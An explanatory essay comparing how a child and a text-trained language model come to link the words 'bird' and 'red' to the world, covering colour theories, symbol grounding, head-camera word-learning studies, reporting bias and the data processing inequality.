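# How words are causally linked to the world in language model training and in human perception

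## Words, things and the causal paths that join them

The sentence "The bird is red" can come from a child at a window, a birdwatcher at a keyboard, or a language model, which is a computer program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large body of it. Most readers would take the sentence to be about a bird and a colour in all three cases. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree over whether they would be right in the model's case. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still deeply divided over whether such a model understands what it reads and writes. Much of the disagreement is about what part birds and redness played in causing the sentence.

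The child's case is the simplest. Light bounced off a male cardinal on the feeder, entered the child's eyes and set off brain activity that ended in speech. If a blue jay had been there instead, the child would have said something else. The birdwatcher saw the same cardinal an hour ago and types from memory, so the causal path is longer, but it also starts at that cardinal, and a blue jay would have led to a different log entry. Suppose, though, that the model produced the sentence as the first line of a story. No cardinal was nearby, and replacing any particular bird with another would not have changed the output. Birds in general still influenced it, because people have looked at birds and written about them for centuries, and the model's training data contains some of that writing. In a world without birds, the data would have been different, and the sentence very probably would have been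 too.

The *referent* of a word is the thing, kind or property in the world that the word stands for. In *Language Writ Large*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (2024) points out that content words such as "cat" have referents while function words such as "if" have only grammatical uses, so in "The bird is red" only "bird" and "red" have referents. A *causal path* is the chain of causes and effects that leads from a referent to a word, a brain state or a state inside a model. A *perceptual path* reaches a learner through the learner's own senses, and a *text path* reaches the learner only through what other people have written. The birdwatcher's log can belong to both, since it is the end of the birdwatcher's perceptual path and, if it enters a training corpus, a link in a model's text path. A *text-trained model* is trained only on text. The term is a simplification, because many current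 models also receive images.

A causal path is more than a correlation, since two effects of the same cause can be correlated without either causing the other. A drop in air pressure lowers a barometer's needle and often brings a storm, so falling needles and storms go together, but pushing the needle down by hand does not bring rain. Written language has many such pairs. The words "bird" and "nest" appear near each other largely because birds build nests and people write about this. To find out whether one thing causes another, we can change the first and see whether the second changes, as in the imagined swap of the cardinal for a blue jay.

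### What "bird" and "red" stand for

Birds are a kind of animal that existed before anyone named them. If two people disagree about whether a bat is a bird, facts about bats and birds settle the question. But philosophers dispute what sort of thing redness is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Color* (1997, revised 2024) sorts the rival theories into six groups, three of which give the clearest contrast.

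Some philosophers hold that redness is a physical property of surfaces, most plausibly something about how they reflect light. The encyclopedia quotes Brian McLaughlin's definition of redness as the property that disposes things to look red to standard perceivers in standard conditions, and that everything so disposed must have. Scientists then have to find out which property that is. Metamers make this harder. These are pairs of surfaces that reflect light differently but match in colour for the same observer under the same lamp. Redness therefore can't be a single pattern of reflection, and physicalists have to say what the different patterns have in common.

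Others identify redness with a power to look red. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Color* gives the usual formula: a thing is yellow if and only if it would look yellow to normal observers under standard conditions. Levine (1998), in *Physicalism and objective colour*, observes that colours then really belong to objects but depend on perceivers. The word "normal" is a problem for this view, because people with normal eyesight disagree about which sample is a pure blue. A sample that looks pure blue to one person looks slightly reddish to another and slightly greenish to a third. Levine reports that C. L. Hardin found no principled way to choose among observers and conditions, and concluded that there are experiences of colour but no coloured objects. On Hardin's view, redness is a quality of experience.

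Ordinary usage may not decide the matter either. Adams and Hansen (2020) looked at experiments that asked large groups of people whether an object's colour belongs to the object or depends on a perceiver. The answers split about evenly, and Adams and Hansen concluded that "the ordinary conception" of colour is a myth, though according to the encyclopedia this conclusion may be premature.

Where the causal path to the word "red" starts depends on which side of the dispute is right. If redness is a property of surfaces, the path begins at the cardinal's feathers, just as the path to "bird" begins at the cardinal. If redness is a quality of experience, the path begins inside perceivers. A child's word then comes from the child's own experience, while a text-trained model is at the end of a path that begins in other people's experiences. If redness is a power to look red, explaining what the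 word stands for requires mentioning both feathers and eyes. Anyone who claims that a model is or is not connected to redness therefore assumes a view of what redness is, a choice that doesn't arise for birds.

### Training a language model

Training begins by cutting text into tokens. A *token* is a piece of text, often a word or part of one, that a language model takes as a unit of input and output. *Understanding and counting tokens*, an OpenAI help page for developers, says that 100 tokens are about 75 English words and that "red", "Red" and "red" with a space in front can become different tokens. An earlier OpenAI page, *What are tokens and how to count them*, gives sample code numbers of 2266 for a lower-case "red" and 2296 for a capitalised one. The model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through many layers. Each layer adds to a token's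 vector some information from the vectors of other tokens. The model then gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) writes this as P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁), the probability of a token given all those before it. The training program compares the prediction with the token that actually came next in the text. It then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, to make that token more probable in that context. The loss, the usual measure of error, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Suppose the text reads "The bird is red" and the model gave "red" a probability of 0.02 after processing the first three words. The loss is −ln 0.02, about 3.9. If updates raise the probability to 0.1, the loss falls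 to about 2.3.

Repeating this procedure over a corpus that often runs to trillions of words produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but follows instructions poorly. Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on smaller and more selective material. They typically start with example prompts paired with good responses, then use people's rankings of the model's outputs to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. A text-trained model receives only tokens as input throughout training, and in the long first stage it is judged only on how well it predicts the next token. Millière and Buckner warn against inferring from this that the finished model only predicts tokens. They call this inference the "redescription fallacy", because the objective used to train a system does not fully describe what the system does.

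### Harnad's dictionary and two kinds of grounding

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how the symbols inside a computer could mean anything to the computer itself, as opposed to the people who read them. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. The learner looks up one string of characters, finds only more strings to look up, and never learns what any of them stands for. Harnad thinks this would be difficult for someone learning Chinese as a second language and impossible for someone learning it as a first language. Codebreakers and students of dead scripts manage something like the second-language task because they already have a first language and experience of the world. In a footnote, he adds that the whole of Chinese literature would help no more than the dictionary, which makes the learner's situation close to that of a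 text-trained model.

Harnad was writing about machines that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and he thought neural networks, which include language models, might be part of the solution. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that the same problem arises for language models, with vectors in place of symbols. Both versions of the argument rest on an intuition about what a learner could get from symbols alone, and Harnad does not prove that the first-language learner must fail.

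His remedy was to tie a basic set of names to the senses. A system would store analogues of the shapes that horses project onto its sensory surfaces, learn which features of those shapes distinguish horses from mules and donkeys, and attach the name "horse" to the result. It would do the same for "stripes". "Zebra" could then be defined in words, as a horse with stripes, and the system could in principle identify the first zebra it encountered. Most words could thus be connected to the world through definitions, provided that some were tied directly to the senses.

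Coelho Mollo and Millière find five things called grounding in the literature, two of which matter most here. *Referential grounding* is whatever makes a word or an internal state be about something in the world, as "Paris", or a map of Paris, is about the city. *Sensorimotor grounding* is the connection of a word or concept to sensory and motor states inside the same system, as when a concept of football is tied to the movements of kicking, the look of a pitch and the sound of a struck ball. They argue that sensorimotor grounding is not enough for referential grounding, because it connects one internal state to another without explaining what makes the sensory state be about anything outside the system.

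Harnad has a partial reply, because he describes the link between sensory states and objects as purely causal. It runs from the object to the sensory surface, and then to the changes left by a history of dealing with such objects. But he also says that a stored likeness no more *means* its object than the image in a camera does, so on his account a causal link is not enough. He also requires the whole system to be able to discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. Coelho Mollo and Millière instead ask for a suitable selection history, which is the process of evolution, learning or training that kept an internal state because of what it did. Both proposals need a causal path and something more, but they differ on whether the addition has to involve senses.

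*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of grounding: perceptual grounding, grounding through reliable channels of information, and social grounding, which comes from taking part in a community's practice of giving reasons. It concludes that language models work around Harnad's problem without solving it, by drawing on the grounding that human language already has.

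### Four questions about a word and its user

Arguments about grounding often slide between questions that have different answers. About the word "bird", and any person or machine that produces it, one can ask:

1. *Reference*: does the word, as this speaker or system uses it, stand for birds?
2. *Information*: do states inside the system vary with facts about birds, so that the states could serve as evidence of those facts?
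3. *Recognition*: can the system pick out a bird when one is there?
4. *Experience*: is there anything it is like, for the system, to see a bird?

For a sighted child who has learned the word, the answer to all four questions is yes, which may be why they are easy to confuse. In other cases, some of the answers are yes and others are no. Someone who has learned the word "ptarmigan" from a novel, and knows only that it is some sort of bird, can ask what ptarmigans eat and be asking about ptarmigans, without being able to tell one from a partridge. Externalists about reference explain this by holding that what a word refers to depends on its history and surroundings as well as on what the speaker knows. Tree rings carry information about past droughts, but no one thinks that a tree trunk refers to droughts or recognises them. A wildlife camera with the right software can sort cardinals from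 crows, but few people would say it experiences red.

A signal can also carry information about something that did not directly cause it. A barometer carries information about a coming storm, even though the storm has not happened yet and so cannot have moved the needle. Theories of representation usually require more. Millière and Buckner give a causal version of one common condition, that an internal state is about birds only if birds reliably cause it. They add that the system must also use the state to produce its behaviour.

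People use the word "understanding" for information, recognition, experience and skill in inference, such as the ability to conclude from "The bird is red" that the animal has feathers and is not blue all over. Harnad (2024) divides understanding into the ability to do things, which he grants that ChatGPT has "to an astounding extent", and a felt side, which he says it lacks. Someone who means inference by the word and someone who means experience can therefore agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it understands "bird". *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) drops the word at this point to avoid merely verbal disputes. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly claim only that some models' internal states can be about the world, and leave open whether those models understand anything.

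## How a child links the word "bird" to birds

A toddler stands at a window while a cardinal eats at the feeder outside. Sunlight strikes the bird, its feathers absorb part of the light, and some of the rest enters the child's eye. The lens focuses it into a small upside-down image on the retina, a sheet of cells at the back of the eye. Photoreceptors, the retina's light-sensitive cells, change their electrical state according to how much light they absorb. Other retinal cells respond to differences between neighbouring photoreceptors, so the optic nerve mostly carries signals about differences in light across the image. In the visual cortex, many cells respond to an edge at a particular angle. Cells further along respond to combinations of edges and then to whole shapes, and some keep responding to the same kind of object when it moves or turns.

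When the cardinal hops from the feeder to a branch, the child follows it with their eyes and sees a single object that has moved. Infants track objects this way well before they speak.

Then the child's father looks at the cardinal, points and says "Bird!" The cardinal now affects the child by two routes. Light travels from its feathers to the child's eye. Light also reaches the father's eye, he recognises the bird, and his voice reaches the child's ear. The child sees the bird and hears the word together because the cardinal caused both.

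Joint attention is two people's coordinated attention to one thing. For *Capturing Joint Attention*, Sander, Çetinçelik and colleagues (2026) filmed 39 mothers playing with their 12-month-olds and picked out the moments when a mother named a toy, as in "This is a duck!" They then compared two definitions of joint attention. One required only that both looked at the toy for at least half a second. The other required one partner to start the exchange, the other to respond and the first to acknowledge the response. Both helped to predict how many words the child would say at 15 months, but the second did so better. According to *Do the Eyes Have It?*, a systematic review of infants' use of eye gaze, most evidence of this kind is correlational. A child who already learns words quickly might also hold a parent's attention for longer.

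Even when someone points at a bird and says "Bird!", the word could mean the feeder, the colour or the hopping. One proposed solution is cross-situational word learning, in which the child keeps track of what tends to be present when people say a word. There is no feeder when someone says "bird" in the park, and the next bird may be brown and asleep. Over many occasions, birds are what the scenes have in common. The child starts to apply the word to new birds, and sometimes to other things. For example, when a butterfly lands on the windowsill, the child says "Bird!" and the father replies, "No, that's a butterfly."

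### From red feathers to "red"

The path to "red" begins with the same light, but the amount that reaches the eye depends on the illumination as well as on the feathers. Colour vision in daylight relies on photoreceptors called cones, and the input to a cone is

C = Σ E(λ) × R(λ) × S(λ)

Here E(λ) is the strength of the illumination at wavelength λ, R(λ) is the share of it that the surface reflects, S(λ) is the cone's sensitivity, and the sum runs over all visible wavelengths. A surface that reflects 60% of a weak light sends back as much light as one that reflects 30% of a light twice as strong, so R(λ) can't be worked out from C alone.

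Most people have three types of cone, with peak sensitivities near 420, 530 and 560 nanometres. A single cone's response depends on both wavelength and intensity, so a dim light near its peak wavelength can have the same effect as a bright light further from that peak. Comparing the responses of different cone types removes much of this ambiguity. Some cells downstream respond to the difference between the long-wave and middle-wave cones, and others to the difference between the short-wave cones and the other two types combined. These differences are called opponent signals. The cardinal's feathers stimulate the long-wave cones much more than the middle-wave ones. The opponent signals don't exactly match what people call red and green, so later stages in the brain must also contribute to the colour a person sees.

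At sunset the light turns redder, so the bird and the snow around the feeder both reflect more long-wave light. The child still sees a red cardinal and white snow, partly because the visual system compares each patch with its surroundings. This effect, called colour constancy, is only approximate. If redness is a property of surfaces, colour constancy lets perceivers track it as the light changes.

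The child also has to learn which shades the word "red" covers. English speakers separate red from pink and orange, while Russian speakers have two basic words for the range that English speakers call blue. Anyone who points to red also points to a red thing, so when the father says "red" at the window, the child could as easily take the word to name the bird. The meaning is clearer when the father uses two cups that differ only in colour.

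### Looking again and being wrong

While the cardinal is in view, the child's visual state continuously depends on it, so even a turn of the bird's head changes that state. This makes the state useful evidence about that bird at that moment, which a memory or a story about birds can't provide in the same way.

The child can also get more evidence by acting. A child who isn't sure what is on the windowsill can move closer, or tap the glass and see whether it flies off. A cup that looks brownish under a lamp may turn out to be red when the child carries it to the window. These actions help the child separate causes from correlations. Birds and nests often appear together, but a child who finds an empty nest, or watches a bird leave one, learns that they are separate things.

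The child can discover the mistake about the butterfly from the father's "No" or by noticing that the butterfly has six legs and no beak and ignores the seed. Only other people can show the child that English speakers reserve "bird" for this group of animals, but they can be mistaken about the animal in front of them. If the father calls a bat a bird, a closer look at its fur and teeth can show that he is wrong.

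Children have some categories before they learn the words for them. Experiments suggest that infants of four to six months already treat some ranges of hue as separate categories. The word "red" then attaches to a grouping that the child already partly has, although its boundaries still depend on the language. It is hard to test how much difference this preparation makes, because children can't be raised without it, but computer models trained on children's recordings have provided some indirect evidence.

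### Learning words from a child's head camera

In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked how much a simple program could learn from what one child saw and heard. The child wore a head-mounted camera from time to time between the ages of 6 and 25 months. From 61 hours of video, about 1% of the child's waking life in that period, the researchers took 600,000 still frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances. Two neural networks turned the frames and the utterances into vectors. Training used no labels for the objects in the frames. It moved the vectors of a frame and an utterance closer together if they came from the same moment, and further apart if they didn't.

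In the main test, the model had to pick which of four frames from the child's recordings matched a word. It scored 61.6% on 22 categories, where guessing would give 25%. A version trained on shuffled pairs, in which the words no longer went with the scenes where people had said them, scored 26.7%. The original model had therefore learned from the pairing of sights and words. When tested on 64 kinds of object, including birds, photographed on a white background, it scored only 34.7%.

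The child's family mostly said "hand" while the child was playing in sand, and the model wrongly came to associate the word with sand. The model had only the recordings, whereas a child can also look at and move their own hands, and a parent can object when the child gets the word wrong. Vong and colleagues acknowledge that the model learned passively, from still frames and written transcripts, and that it benefited indirectly from the child's choices about where to look.

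The basic result has held up with other children. Vong and Lake (2026), in *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*, trained separate models on recordings from the original child and two others, using automatic transcripts. The models scored 51%, 49% and 43% on 41 categories. With objects on white backgrounds, the best model for the original child reached about 37%, but those for the other two reached about 30% and 28%. Vong and Lake suggest that the differences reflect how often the speech matched the scene. This can't be the full explanation, since the second and third children had similar numbers of well-matched examples (3,514 and 3,223), but their models' scores on the 41 categories differed by six points. The tests also covered only concrete nouns, so they show little about how a child learns words like "red".

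A more serious objection is that the original model went through its shuffled data up to 400 times, while a child lives through each day once. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, report the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers's argument that this makes such models uninformative about children. When they presented the recordings in chronological order, a single pass with the original method scored 27.5%, barely above chance. A new method, which replayed stored moments and also learned from the video alone, raised this to 43.4%, against 57.3% for training on shuffled data. So repeated passes through the full data aren't essential, but the replay needed a large memory, which in its standard form had room for the equivalent of 60% of the video.

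*Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (Frank, Tan and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, used 2,441 hours of video from 48 children and compared models that started with different visual systems. The model with the best visual system, which had already learned from about 1.7 billion internet pictures, scored 81.6% on 60 kinds of object photographed on plain backgrounds. Models whose visual systems had learned only from the children's video scored far lower, though still above chance. The gap remained when the models were tested on frames from the children's own surroundings. Matching words to things seems to be fairly easy for a learner that can already see well. Children may get their ability to see well from experience, evolution or both, and Frank and colleagues leave this open.

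Models trained on head-camera video do worse on harder tests. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) found that two kinds of these models performed near chance on a benchmark that covers adjectives and grammar as well as nouns.

Much of the speech around a child doesn't describe what the child can see. Frank and colleagues used an AI system to rate whether each utterance referred to something visible in the frame, and it classified 10% of them that way. Checks against human judgements suggested that the true figure was about 16%. Training on only the matching utterances raised the best score to 88.8%. One-year-olds have lived through more hours than the recordings contain and recognise few of the test words, but during the next year their knowledge grows much faster than that of any of these models. Memory, attention and social understanding are all developing at the same time,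 and the researchers can only speculate about which matters most.

### Do concepts reuse the senses?

The head-camera models connect words to images, but they don't show what a child's concept of a bird consists of. Supporters of *grounded cognition* think a concept reuses the sensory and motor states a person was in when dealing with the thing. On this view, thinking of an apple re-creates some of its redness, sweetness and crunch. *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* (Friedrich, Fischer and Raab, 2025) describes the best-known version, perceptual symbol systems, in which the brain stores fragments of past perceptions and later recombines them. Someone who hears that there is a cup on the table would partly re-create the shape of a table and the colour of a cup. The rival view is that concepts are *amodal*, meaning they have no sensory format, much as the word "lamp" looks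 nothing like a lamp.

Brain imaging gives the theory some support. Understanding the word "kick" activates brain areas similar to those involved in kicking. But this overlap could also arise if people first retrieved the concept and then imagined a kick, so it doesn't show that the concept consists of that activity. Democracy and justice are also hard to explain with the theory, because they don't look or feel like anything in particular. Supporters reply that emotions, bodily feelings and language can ground concepts too. This covers more cases but makes the theory harder to refute. People born blind also know a good deal about colour, so seeing red can't be necessary for every part of the concept of red.

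Friedrich and colleagues are sympathetic to grounded cognition, but they think its main theories became too detailed too early, which led to vague terms and unsystematic experiments. They report that the most widely accepted view is now a hybrid, with both sensory and amodal formats. They also claim that a language model doesn't truly know what "red" means, because it has only the patterns in how the word occurs with others, such as "apple" and "sunrise". Their argument depends on the assumption that the experience of red gives the word its meaning, and it doesn't answer Coelho Mollo and Millière's objection to sensorimotor grounding.

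### Intermediate signals and absent cows

Like all perception, a child's perception of a bird depends on a chain of intermediate steps. Sunlight reflects off the bird's feathers and reaches the child's retina, which sends electrical signals to the brain. At any step, something other than a bird could in principle produce the same signal, as a good hologram might. A text-trained model is also linked to birds through intermediate steps, so their presence can't be what separates the child from the model. A better candidate is what the chain allows the child to do, such as look at the same bird again.

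Children also learn many words without seeing what they stand for. In *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2025) estimated that speech closely matched the child's view only 12.64% of the time in recordings from 19 children. Some of the other speech was about things far away, as when one parent promised, "when we go back to Ohio, you'll see lots of cows." Children can learn new words by overhearing them, though Vong and Lake note that in experiments the words often had to be relevant to what the child could see. Most people can learn "dinosaur" only from books and other people.

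Talk contains information about meaning even without pictures. Frank and colleagues trained a simple model only on the utterances in their recordings, then compared its estimates of how closely nouns are related to adults' judgements. The correlation was 0.45, compared with 0.31 for the model that had learned to match words to images. The image-based model still captured something about the adults' judgements that the utterance-only model missed.

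## How a model trained on text links the token "bird" to birds

The birdwatcher who saw the cardinal goes indoors and types, "A male cardinal came to the feeder, bright red against the snow." Before she could write this, the bird had to affect her as it affected the child. It reflected light into her eyes, which set off brain activity that ended in recognition. The text path therefore includes a perceptual path, followed by many more steps.

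First she decides that the visit is worth a note, though she wrote nothing about the earlier sparrows because they come every day. Then she chooses her words, which leave out the exact shade of the feathers and the angle of the head. She posts the note on a birding website, and some months later an AI developer's software copies the page. Filtering programs remove duplicates, spam and pages that look badly written. Her page passes, and a tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, turns her sentence into a sequence of code numbers.

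In training, the model predicts the token after "bright". The birdwatcher wrote "red", so the training program changes the weights slightly to make "red" more probable there. Other texts about birds change the same weights, some reinforcing the effect of her note and some undoing it. Later, a user asks the finished model what colour a male cardinal is. The vector for "cardinal" takes in information from the surrounding words layer by layer, which helps to distinguish the bird from the churchman. The last layer gives "red" a high probability, and the software prints it.

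Like the model's story in the first section, this answer depends much more on what cardinals are like in general than on any one bird. It would almost certainly have been the same if a blue jay had been at the feeder that morning, but it would have been different if cardinals had always been blue.

Things other than birds also cause the token "bird" to appear in text. Novelists write about phoenixes, and people say that the early bird gets the worm without thinking of any animal. One encyclopedia sentence can appear on a thousand websites, and the copies add no new observations. Older language models wrote some of the text on the web, so a causal path can run from birds through people and one model into another. Most of these paths eventually lead back to birds. The proverb, for example, exists because birds eat worms, though how often people repeat it has little to do with what birds are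 doing.

A learner has to use context to tell these cases apart. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) describes Knext, a program that extracted general claims from text. Knext found 327 instances of the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun, and 126 of the claim that the Sun may revolve around the Earth. The second claim could have come from a fantastical story, or from a sentence whose "not" the program missed.

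### Where the text path differs from the child's

A bird usually affects the training text only if someone notices it. The model therefore relies on people to notice birds and identify them correctly, whereas a child can see a bird directly. If a birdwatcher mistakes a reddish house finch for a cardinal and writes "cardinal", that word goes into the corpus, and the training program adjusts the weights to make it more probable.

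By the time a model is trained on a birdwatcher's note about a cardinal at her feeder, the cardinal has left and may be dead. A child watching the bird sees it turn its head, but nothing the bird does during training affects the model. Developers usually keep the weights fixed after training, so if a species then dies out, the model may go on describing it as living until someone retrains it or a user pastes in the news.

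The child could move closer to the windowsill or tap the glass. During its initial training, a model processes documents that people have selected, and it can't check with the birdwatcher whether the bird was really that red or only looked it in the sunset. Once in use, a model can put questions to a user or search the web, and the answers may well expose a mistake. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, introduced in the first section, counts the results of such searches as more human content, so on that view they lengthen the text path without replacing it.

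The model also learns from words, while the child learns from light. "Bright red" covers many shades, and the note doesn't specify which one the birdwatcher saw. This lack of detail depends partly on what people choose to write down, because a table of reflectance measurements can record differences that no eye would detect. Text can also include facts that no single glance could show, such as that cardinals don't migrate.

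The model's great advantage is the number of observers it learns from. The child has seen the birds of one garden, perhaps a dozen species. A large corpus can contain the work of ornithologists, poultry farmers and hunters on several continents, including people who dissected birds or followed them by satellite. If the birdwatcher mistakes a finch for a cardinal, the corpus still contains correct descriptions of both birds by thousands of other people. Pooling these descriptions corrects mistakes that observers make independently, but not habits that nearly all of them share, such as leaving out what everyone already knows.

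### Reporting bias among 1,000 birds

*Reporting bias* is the gap between how often something occurs and how often people write about it. Suppose a species has 1,000 birds, 950 brown and 50 white. Writers seldom mention a bird's color when it is brown, but are more likely to when it is white.

| Colour | Birds | Share whose colour writers mention | Mentions in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | 950 | 2% | 19 |
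| White | 50 | 40% | 20 |

A learner who took the mentions at face value would conclude that 20 in 39, or 51%, of the birds were white. The true figure is 5%. A learner who knew the two reporting rates could undo the distortion by dividing each count by its rate: 19 ÷ 0.02 = 950 brown birds and 20 ÷ 0.40 = 50 white ones. To get the proportions right, it would be enough to know that writers mention white 20 times as readily as brown. (With counts this small, chance alone could shift the estimate of brown birds by a couple of hundred.)

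The mentions alone don't determine the rates. If there were 487 brown birds and 513 white ones, and writers mentioned the colour of 3.9% of each, the text would also contain about 19 mentions of brown and 20 of white. Knowing the total number of birds doesn't help, because it is 1,000 in both cases.

The rates have to come from other parts of the text. A survey team may have recorded the colour of every bird it caught, or a field guide may state that white individuals are rare. Gordon and Van Durme point out less direct clues, such as "Both my legs hurt", which presupposes that people have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break", which implies that dropped glasses often break. Similarly, "I couldn't believe it, a white one!" suggests that white is unusual for the species. A learner could also compare surveys with casual notes for sparrows and blackbirds, estimate how much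 more readily people mention a surprising colour, and apply that estimate to this species.

This last method assumes that writers treat all species alike, which may be false. According to Gordon and Van Durme, people also report unsurprising things that matter to them, such as the homes destroyed in a forest fire, and leave out unusual things that don't matter, such as a scratch on someone's left arm. These habits also differ between newspapers, novels and encyclopedias, so no single correction factor would work for all text.

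Training to predict the next token doesn't directly reward learning the true proportion. The best prediction for the colour word gives "white" a probability of about 50% in casual notes and 5% in survey tables. A model that predicts both kinds of text well has to learn both figures, and which one it produces may depend on whether the prompt resembles a diary or a survey.

### Experiments on reporting bias

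Gordon and Van Durme counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006 and showed that how often something is mentioned can differ greatly from how common it is. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. Phrases such as "my eyes" appeared 18 million times and those such as "my spleen" 47,000 times, though almost everyone has both. In the United States that year, motorcycles crashed about 101,000 times and planes 83 times, but plane crashes appeared in the web text more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes. They also recount that an AI system called Cyc once concluded that everyone born before 1900 had been famous, because it had information only about famous people from that period.

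In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) used colours to test directly whether language models inherit the bias. "Green banana", for example, is more than four times as common as "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books. The researchers asked online workers how often each of 521 familiar objects comes in each of 11 colours, then had text-trained models complete sentences such as "Most bananas are…". On average, the models' answers correlated more strongly with the counts in books (about 0.63) than with people's judgements (0.40 to 0.43). Paik and colleagues concluded that reporting bias inherently limits training on text alone.

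Results from larger models soon cast doubt on this. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-3 and PaLM models, with up to 540 billion weights, on the same objects in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* For objects with one typical colour, choosing the colour that books mention most for each object gives the right answer 44% of the time. The largest GPT-3 model, with five worked examples in its prompt, was right 82% of the time. Across all the objects, PaLM's correlation with human judgements rose from 0.53 to 0.66 between its smallest and largest versions, while its correlation with the book counts fell from 0.62 to 0.60.

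The book counts included only colour words that came just before the noun, so they left out sentences like "Ripe bananas are yellow." Liu and colleagues suggest that the large models may have memorised longer passages of this kind, or learned what "most" implies in a question about colour. Either way, the text contained what the models needed to correct the bias, but the smaller models did not learn it.

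The newest results are less encouraging about scale, though they come from models trained on captioned pictures. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) observe that people rarely write that a cat is to the left of a dog, or that a photo contains no parrots. They estimate that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION, a collection of captioned web images, describe a visible spatial relation. Models trained on LAION had to decide whether one household object was on, under, left of or right of another. They scored between 26% and 31%, where guessing would give 25%, and one of the smallest models scored best. On captions containing "not", they did much worse than chance because they tended to ignore the word. Adding captions translated from other languages lowered three of the four scores, which suggests that speakers of other languages leave out these details too.

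Kamath and colleagues also asked people to caption 100 pictures under different instructions. With the instructions from an existing dataset, 2% of the captions contained a true negation, compared with 52% when the instructions asked for negations. The writers could evidently describe what was absent but normally saw no reason to. Machine-written captions had similar gaps. GPT-4 was instructed to mention positions when it wrote much of the data for another model, but some of its captions put objects on the wrong side.

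Scale may have fixed errors about the colour of bananas but not errors about "left of" because a model can apply a colour word learned from one object to others. A model that has learned "black" from shoes can apply it to a horse, whereas "before a game" and "before an exam" describe scenes that look different. Commercial models did far better on the same tests. OpenAI's o1 scored 98% on spatial relations and 65% on negation, but its training data is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether scale or better captions explain the higher scores. The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models perform.

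### The data processing inequality

A theorem of information theory sets a limit on how far any learner can correct for what its text leaves out. The *mutual information* I(X; Y) measures, in bits, how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. The data processing inequality then holds for any model that learns from text alone:

I(world; model) ≤ I(world; text)

The proof splits the information that the text and the model jointly carry about the world in two ways:

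I(world; text) + I(world; model | text) = I(world; model) + I(world; text | model)

The second term on the left is the information about the world that the model adds to the text. It is zero because everything else that goes into training, such as the random starting weights, has nothing to do with birds. The last term on the right can't be negative, so I(world; model) can't exceed I(world; text). If the model is fine-tuned on people's rankings, those rankings have to be counted with the text.

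Suppose a learner starts with even odds on the two versions of the species, 950 brown birds or 487, and both would have led to exactly the same text. The text then carries zero bits about which version is true, and no training method can do better than chance. If the text also contains the sentence "White ones are rare," which writers would have included only in the first case, it carries the one bit the learner needs.

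*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) uses the inequality to argue that bigger models can't recover what their training text never contained. For example, if an analyst reduces a loss triangle, an insurer's table of how claims grow over the years, to a sentence, no model can recover the table from that sentence. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) makes a related argument about meaning. It constructs artificial languages in which an utterance and its context together determine what a speaker means, but the utterance alone carries only a chosen share of that information. At the lowest setting, the utterance alone reveals nothing, much like "Look at that one!" over the telephone. Neural networks given only the utterances never exceeded the theoretical maximum. Writers often put the context into words too, as the birdwatcher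 did with the feeder and the snow, so the maximum for ordinary text could be much higher.

Similarly, a brain that learned only from its senses could have no more information about the world than its senses provided, so I(world; brain) ≤ I(world; senses). (A real brain also inherits structure from evolution, so the right-hand side should include its genes.) For example, two surfaces that reflect light differently can look the same under a lamp, in which case they are called metamers, and no amount of thought will make them look different. But a child can carry both to a window, where they may look different in daylight. This gives the child new input and raises the right-hand side, whereas a model in its initial training can't affect what it processes next.

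The inequality compares a model with the text it was trained on, so it doesn't show that text contains less information than the senses provide. A corpus can't contain more information about birds than its writers together gathered, but it can easily contain more than one child will ever see, including where Arctic terns spend the northern winter. The inequality also doesn't show how much of the available information a learner can use. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) accepts the inequality but warns that people sometimes draw conclusions from it that it doesn't support, since further computation can make more of a fixed amount of information usable. For example, existing records of ringed birds may contain enough information to work out a migration route that nobody has yet identified. The inequality is only about information,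 so it leaves open whether the token "bird" refers to birds.

### Does the model solve the grounding problem or bypass it?

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, published in December 2025, diagrams how a person gets from a question to an answer with and without a language model. On the human path, the person consults books and websites and interprets them. A separate arrow connects the person to the world through experience. On the model's path, the person turns the question into a prompt, the trained model produces a string of tokens, and the person interprets the string. Both paths end in a set of propositions, so their results can be compared. The model's answer is sound if everything in it also belongs to the human set. If someone asks what photosynthesis needs, "light and carbon dioxide" is sound but incomplete because it leaves out water, while "light, carbon dioxide and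 soil" is a hallucination.

The model's path has no step in which the model experiences the world, and the paper concludes from this that models bypass Harnad's symbol grounding problem without solving it. Because people's words are already connected to things, their writing contains regularities that reflect the world, and the model learns these in training. It learns how people describe Paris or snow, and a human reader connects its output to the city or the snow, so the model can be useful without any grounding of its own.

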